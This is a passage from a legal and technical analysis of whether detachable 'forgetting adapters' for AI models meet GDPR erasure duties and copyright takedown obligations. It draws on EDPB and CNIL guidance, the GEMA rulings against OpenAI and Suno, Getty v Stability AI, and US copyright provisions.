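This reasoning is weakest when the company had no lawful basis for using the data, because Article 17 then requires erasure without any balancing of interests. The EDPB says authorities may require a company to erase part of its dataset, all of it, or even the model, but should still consider whether the measure is proportionate and technically and financially feasible.

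The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. If retraining is disproportionate, it recommends filtering the system's outputs, provided the company shows that people can't get round the filters. It describes machine unlearning as a promising area of research but doesn't include it among the main techniques available today.

It isn't clear whether the CNIL would treat a forgetting adapter as a filter. An adapter on a hosted model does much the same job, since it prevents certain outputs and users can't switch it off. But the CNIL says the most robust measures work on the system around the model, not on the model. Its standard is also demanding, since even a reworded question that still produces the person's address gets round the adapter.

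A forgetting adapter is probably easiest to defend as a temporary measure. A company normally has one month to answer an erasure request, and can extend this by two months for complex cases. The CNIL allows it to group requests into a periodic retraining, using filters in the meantime if it can't retrain soon enough. An adapter could suppress the data until the model is retrained, and the company wouldn't have to argue that suppression is a permanent substitute for erasure.

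Adapters that take little computing time to train may also make erasure requests harder to refuse. The CNIL expects companies to keep up with technical progress, and warns that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today. That full retraining is expensive is a poor reason to do nothing if a company can suppress someone's details with a few hours of computing.

If a company keeps old forget sets so that it can retrain a single adapter for each new batch of requests, it would need a separate legal justification for keeping data that people asked it to delete. Wanting to maintain the adapter may not be enough.

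### A proposed rule for sensitive data

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, includes a rule that explicitly accepts suppression in some cases. The rule covers special categories of data, such as health, religion and political opinions. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) explain that a company that finds such data in its model despite trying to keep it out would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to protect the data from being used in outputs, disclosed publicly or otherwise accessed by third parties. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation that removal may be disproportionate when it would require re-engineering the model.

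A forgetting adapter could help a host meet this rule. It would help a publisher of open weights much less, because third parties could still get access to the data by downloading the base model. The rule also wouldn't cover ordinary personal data, such as an address or a debt. It sets conditions for using sensitive data and doesn't redefine erasure under Article 17.

The Digital Omnibus is not yet law. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the dispute over whether weights contain such data would probably continue. The EDPB and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions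 have asked for clarity on how far the exception for leftover sensitive data extends, according to the slides for *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

### Telling others who have copies

Two provisions of the GDPR deal with copies that others hold. Article 19 requires a controller that erases personal data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made the data public to take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers using the data that the person has asked them to erase any links to it or copies of it.

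The EDPB says that Article 19 may be relevant when one company develops a model and another deploys it. Applying Article 17(2) to open weights requires the further inference that publishing a model from which anyone can extract a person's data makes that data public. This inference follows fairly naturally from the EDPB's test, but not from the Hamburg authority's position.

Both provisions require a notice, but a notice alone doesn't give the recipient a practical way to comply. The owner of a fine-tuned model may have no forget set and no means of retraining, so an erasure request might achieve nothing. Sending a forgetting adapter with the notice would at least give the owner a way to suppress the data. The CNIL similarly encourages providers that rely on filters to give deployers the means to apply them. It also recommends keeping records of downloads where possible, and using contracts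 to make users switch to updated versions.

The adapter may reveal more to recipients than the notice needs to. The CNIL prefers general rules that block personal data over a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, because changes in the outputs can help identify those people. A forgetting adapter trained on named individuals is effectively a blacklist stored in weights. Outsiders have identified forgotten names from a model's refusals, and comparing a model before and after unlearning can help recover the deleted text.

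If people can extract someone's name or details from the adapter and base together, the adapter file may count as personal data under the EDPB's test, in which case publishing it would need its own legal basis. A publisher could reduce this risk by training the adapter to withhold private addresses, debts and similar details about anyone who isn't a public figure. This would follow the CNIL's preference for general rules and avoid singling out the people who complained. But the adapter would have to change much more of the model's behaviour, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would reliably suppress one particular person's details.

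### One request in three deployments

Suppose Clara finds that a European company's language model outputs her home address and an old debt when someone types her name. The company scraped both from a web forum. She objects, and the company has no compelling reason to keep using the data. It repeats her prompt to confirm that the model has memorised the details, deletes her records from its training data and trains a forgetting adapter.

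**A hosted model.** The company has never released the weights, and people can use the model only through its website. It merges the adapter into the version that users reach and tests it with reworded, indirect and adversarial questions. It also removes Clara from the data for the next training run. The CNIL recommends explaining to people how their request was handled, so the company should tell Clara that it has suppressed her details in the current model but not yet retrained it. The duty to respond on time is settled law. The CNIL's advice on filters suggests that suppression is acceptable until the model is retrained, but the company will struggle to defend it if users can still get her address. Under the Hamburg authority's approach, Clara has no claim against the model itself, so reliably keeping her details out of its answers might be enough permanently.

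The company has also licensed the weights to a bank, which fine-tuned them and runs the result on its own servers. If the weights contain Clara's data, the company should notify the bank under Article 19, since it knows who received them and telling the bank would take little effort. The company can't avoid this by claiming that it only suppressed the data, because that would admit the data hadn't been erased. The bank is a controller for its own use of the model, so Clara can also send it a request directly. The bank could attach the adapter without losing its fine-tuning, but it has to test the result on its own version, because the forgetting may not transfer. If the test fails, the bank needs another remedy, such as an output filter or fine-tuning again from a retrained base model.

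The company has also put the base model on a public page, where thousands of people have downloaded it anonymously. It can't contact them individually, so Article 19 doesn't require it to. But if the weights make Clara's data public, it still has to take reasonable steps under Article 17(2). Those steps probably include replacing the base with a merged or retrained version and posting a notice that asks people to delete the old one, without naming her. Leaving the old base online with an adapter beside it would be very hard to reconcile with a duty to erase her address.

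Publishing the adapter separately would help owners who want to comply, but it might also draw attention to Clara. The company could reduce that risk by combining her request with many others and sending the file only to owners who register, although any of them could pass it on. A business that downloaded the base has its own duties under the GDPR, but the regulation does not apply to someone who uses it purely for personal purposes at home. The company has no technical way to make either one attach the adapter.

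## Whether it meets copyright takedown duties

Whether a forgetting adapter meets a copyright takedown duty depends mainly on whether the unchanged base weights are a copy of the protected work. If they are, a publisher who offers the base model with an adapter is still distributing a copy. If only the outputs infringe, suppressing them may be enough. A German court has treated memorised works in a model as copies, an English court has held that a model was not an infringing copy, and US courts haven't decided. No court or model-hosting site appears to have considered a detachable forgetting module, so advice to publishers has to rely on cases about ordinary models.

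### Germany

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, and won in Munich in November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found that both the model's memorisation of the lyrics and their delivery to users counted as reproduction. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers preparing the training data, but not training the model. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany.

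GEMA won a second case in July 2026, against the US company Suno, whose model generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the model each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, but no melody. They obtained recognisable versions of five well-known songs and the chorus of a sixth. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 4 times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

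Munich Regional Court I (2026) reasoned in four steps:

1. A reproduction is any physical fixation of a work from which people can perceive it, either directly or with technical help.
2. The outputs were too close to the songs for chance to explain, and the lyrics didn't dictate the melodies. The model must therefore have memorised the songs.
3. The memorised songs are fixed in the model's parameters, which Suno stored on servers in Germany.
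4. Users can hear the songs by typing a simple prompt on an ordinary device.

Suno objected that its model's parameters were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that only the six disputed works mattered. It compared the model to MP3 and progressive JPEG files, which are still copies of a work even though an MP3 discards part of the original sound and a progressive JPEG scatters an image's information across the file.

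The court also held that a model can be a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. If access is difficult, the work might not be available to the public, but the model would still be a reproduction. By that reasoning, a base model that has memorised a song is still a copy when a forgetting adapter is attached, because anyone with full access can detach the adapter.

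Merging the adapter might not change this. If an expert could restore the song by adjusting a few of the merged model's internal activations, the court's reasoning suggests that the model still contains a copy. The publisher would have a better defence if recovery required further training on parts of the song, because whoever did the training would be supplying some of the protected material.

Suno said it had filters that blocked copyrighted lyrics and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA answered that these measures addressed only outputs, not memorisation. The court banned both the outputs and the storage of the songs as parameters in Germany. A publisher who relied on suppression alone would face the same objection from GEMA.

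Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the case as still under appeal on 19 August. Suno can also appeal. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the OpenAI ruling interprets reproduction too broadly by applying it to incidental memorisation.

The EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the question. It already has a case about a chatbot's use of press articles, Like Company v Google. Hong reports for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted the risk of memorisation. One replied that statistical systems can't completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence of it in this case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the Advocate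 General advised the court on 3 November 2026 that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it reuses press articles in real time. A forgetting adapter would probably not help with that, because the chatbot retrieves the articles from the web instead of recalling them from its weights.

### England

The High Court ruled on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty had dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed. The judge found that the model's weights were not an infringing copy and did not store one. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

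Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, points out that Getty didn't try to show that the weights contained a reproduction of any picture. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge rejected this, holding that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. The ruling therefore gives publishers little reassurance about a model that can recite a book, and it conflicts with the Munich rulings less than the outcomes suggest.

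Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had won permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists that appeal as pending. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reported no appeal ruling in either country.

If Getty wins on this point, a forgetting adapter is unlikely to help, even if it completely removes the pictures. The model would infringe because making it involved copying them, regardless of what it can still reproduce. Only a model retrained without them would clearly avoid infringing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects such a ruling to cover only the downloadable weights, because the web version runs on servers outside the UK. The ruling would then affect publishers of open weights, who have the most reason to ship an adapter.

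### The United States

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the statute and existing cases of little help with model weights. They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work in the model's outputs. They call this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

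So far, US courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. They haven't decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised.

Even a model that contains a copy might be lawful under fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Limits on outputs can support this defence. Munich Regional Court I had to apply US law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and it discussed the American ruling on Google's book search. Google had scanned whole books, but a search showed at most three excerpts, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked one page in ten. Readers couldn't piece together a useful substitute for the book, which supported Google's fair-use defence even though its scans were copies.

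In a hosted model, a forgetting adapter could similarly keep users from getting the book's text, even though the weights still hold it. A developer who releases the base weights is in a weaker legal position, because that is closer to distributing scans of the book.

### Applying the extraction test

Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a model's publisher would want the court to examine the model with the adapter attached, because the test concerns the model's output and most people will run the model as supplied. A user who removes the adapter has chosen to change the product, so the publisher could argue that the user is responsible for the result. Testing the model with the adapter attached would also reward publishers for suppressing works that they can't afford to remove by retraining.

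A rights holder would want the court to test the files as distributed. The base model can produce the copyrighted text without the adapter, so distributing them together is like selling an unabridged novel with stickers to cover one chapter. If the base model reproduces a book when given its first line, it will do the same for someone who downloads the adapter but doesn't load it.

The rights holder has the better argument when the publisher offers the base and the adapter as separate files, but the publisher does when users can reach only a hosted model, since they can't detach the adapter. A merged model falls between these cases. If the publisher also distributes the adapter, someone can subtract it from the merged model with a short script. If not, the result should depend on how well the merged model resists the recovery methods people would realistically use.

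Suno's prices show how little an adapter might change the result, even on a hosted service. Each prompt produces two recordings, so 176 prompts produce 352, which fits within the $10 monthly plan for 500 songs. If an adapter made a recognisable copy of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ten times rarer, a user might need 1,760 prompts and 3,520 recordings, or two months of the $30 monthly plan for 2,000 songs. A court would have to decide whether extraction that costs $60 is still straightforward. If Suno released its weights, a user could avoid the extra cost by leaving the adapter off.

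The Munich court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available for the public to access whenever they chose, because a user might need up to 176 attempts. But GEMA won on a broader right to communicate works to the public, and the number of attempts did not affect whether the model stored a copy. Making extraction harder can therefore defeat some claims but not others.

The adapter file may cause a copyright problem of its own. Reversing the sign of an adapter made by subtraction recovers the one trained to reproduce the book. If the reversed adapter and the base together can reproduce passages, a court that followed the Munich reasoning could treat the file as another copy. Direct training avoids this problem, but the publisher usually still has to copy the book into a forget set. The publisher should get the rights holder's permission for that copy or identify an exception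 that covers it.

### Injunctions against outputs

An adapter is most likely to help a provider comply with an injunction that forbids a hosted model from producing a work. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still expected providers to prevent further infringement. The firm suggests output guidelines, filters, licences and retraining future versions. An adapter could supplement the filters, but it wouldn't satisfy a separate order against storing the work.

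The adapter would have to suppress more than exact copies, because the Suno order also covers parts of the songs and recognisable arrangements, including versions with changed notes, chords or tempo. A test of word-for-word recall, such as the one in MUSE, wouldn't detect comparable changes to a text. The host would also need about 526 independent attempts per work, none producing a recognisable result, to rule out with 95% confidence that 1 in 176 attempts or more would produce one. Each breach of the Suno order carries a fine of up to €250,000. German courts impose such fines only when the defendant is at fault, so careful testing could also help a host defend itself.

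Suno couldn't avoid the order just by moving its model. It told the court late in the case that it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The court refused to consider this, and added that the statement wouldn't have removed the risk of repetition anyway. Only a binding promise with a penalty for breaking it would have done so. A German court would probably want the same promise from a host that installed an adapter after a complaint.

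Parties to a US lawsuit have accepted output suppression as an interim measure. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics in Claude's outputs. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement that required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers report that the guardrails aren't working, Anthropic has to investigate and tell them in writing how it will fix the problem or that it won't. The agreement resolved only part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction. It didn't require Anthropic to remove lyrics from the weights, and Anthropic didn't admit infringement. In March 2025 the judge refused the publishers' separate request to stop Anthropic using their lyrics in training while the case continued.

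A host could use a forgetting adapter for the same purpose. A duty to investigate reported failures would suit this approach well, because tests before release can't cover every prompt and the host can retrain the adapter when someone reports a failure.

A company can also use its guardrails as part of its defence. The music company BMG has brought its own case against Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic asked the court to dismiss BMG's claim about the outputs of models released after the Concord complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic argued that BMG's six examples all date from 2023 and that BMG itself says the later models have stronger guardrails. The hearing is due on 24 February 2027. Anthropic didn't ask the court to dismiss the claims about copying for training, and stronger guardrails would not be a defence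 against those.

### Notices to sites that host weights

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects a website from damages for infringing files that its users upload, provided the site meets certain conditions. One is that it quickly removes the material, or disables access to it, after receiving a valid notice. In the notice, the rights holder has to identify the work and the infringing material, give enough information for the site to find that material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site normally restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the rights holder sues.

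If a notice identifies the base weights, adding a forgetting adapter to the same page doesn't remove them or disable access to them. A site that accepted the adapter as a response would risk losing its protection. Replacing the base weights with a merged model is a better response because it removes the identified file, but the rights holder could send another notice if the merged model still reproduced the work.

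A site that refuses a notice loses the protection, but the rights holder still has to prove infringement. Since US courts haven't decided whether weights can be a copy, an uploader might reasonably dispute the notice. Many sites would probably remove the file first because that is safer for them.

An adapter may be more useful to people who have uploaded fine-tuned versions. Suppose a base model has memorised a novel, and a thousand models fine-tuned from it on the same site have inherited the memorised text. The rights holder could send notices about all of them, and most owners couldn't retrain without the novel. An owner who merged the publisher's adapter into their model, tested the result and replaced the old file with it might keep a working model online. Section 512 doesn't guarantee that the site or the rights holder will accept this, so it would be safer to get their agreement first.

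### Destruction of infringing copies

Section 503(b) allows a US court, in its final judgment, to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and of masters, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. A rights holder could therefore ask the court to order a model's destruction even if the weights aren't a copy, by arguing that they can be used to reproduce infringing copies.

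Attaching an adapter destroys nothing, so it wouldn't comply with an order to destroy the base. But judges have discretion, and the phrase "other reasonable disposition" could allow them to accept an alternative. A developer could propose to merge the adapter into the base, destroy the original base and the separate adapter file, and show that the merged model no longer reproduces the work. This would be most persuasive if the model had memorised one book among millions and retraining would cost far more than the harm. It would be least persuasive if the developer had already released the base, because an order against the developer wouldn't cover copies that other people hold.

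In its 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained. A similar agreement could treat the source files, the weights and the outputs separately, and use a forgetting adapter only for the outputs.

### What AI music firms promise

Some AI music companies tell musicians that the companies can remove their songs from a model later if the musicians change their minds. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy regards this promise as practically fiction. Castle warns that agreeing to remove songs from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. He has set up a public collection of technical research and policy analysis so that musicians can check such claims.

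This check relies on published research and did not test any company's product. Houghton's article doesn't name a company that makes the promise or describe an experiment on such a company's model. Castle is right to be sceptical about deleting songs mixed into a model's main weights, but a company could make deletion possible by keeping each label's catalogue in a removable data module from the start.

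A musician offered this kind of licence should ask which weights their recordings will change. If they will change a shared base model, the contract should require retraining after withdrawal, or at least independent tests of any suppression. The tester should prompt the model repeatedly with the original lyrics and title, as GEMA did, and compare its outputs with those of a model that never trained on the songs.
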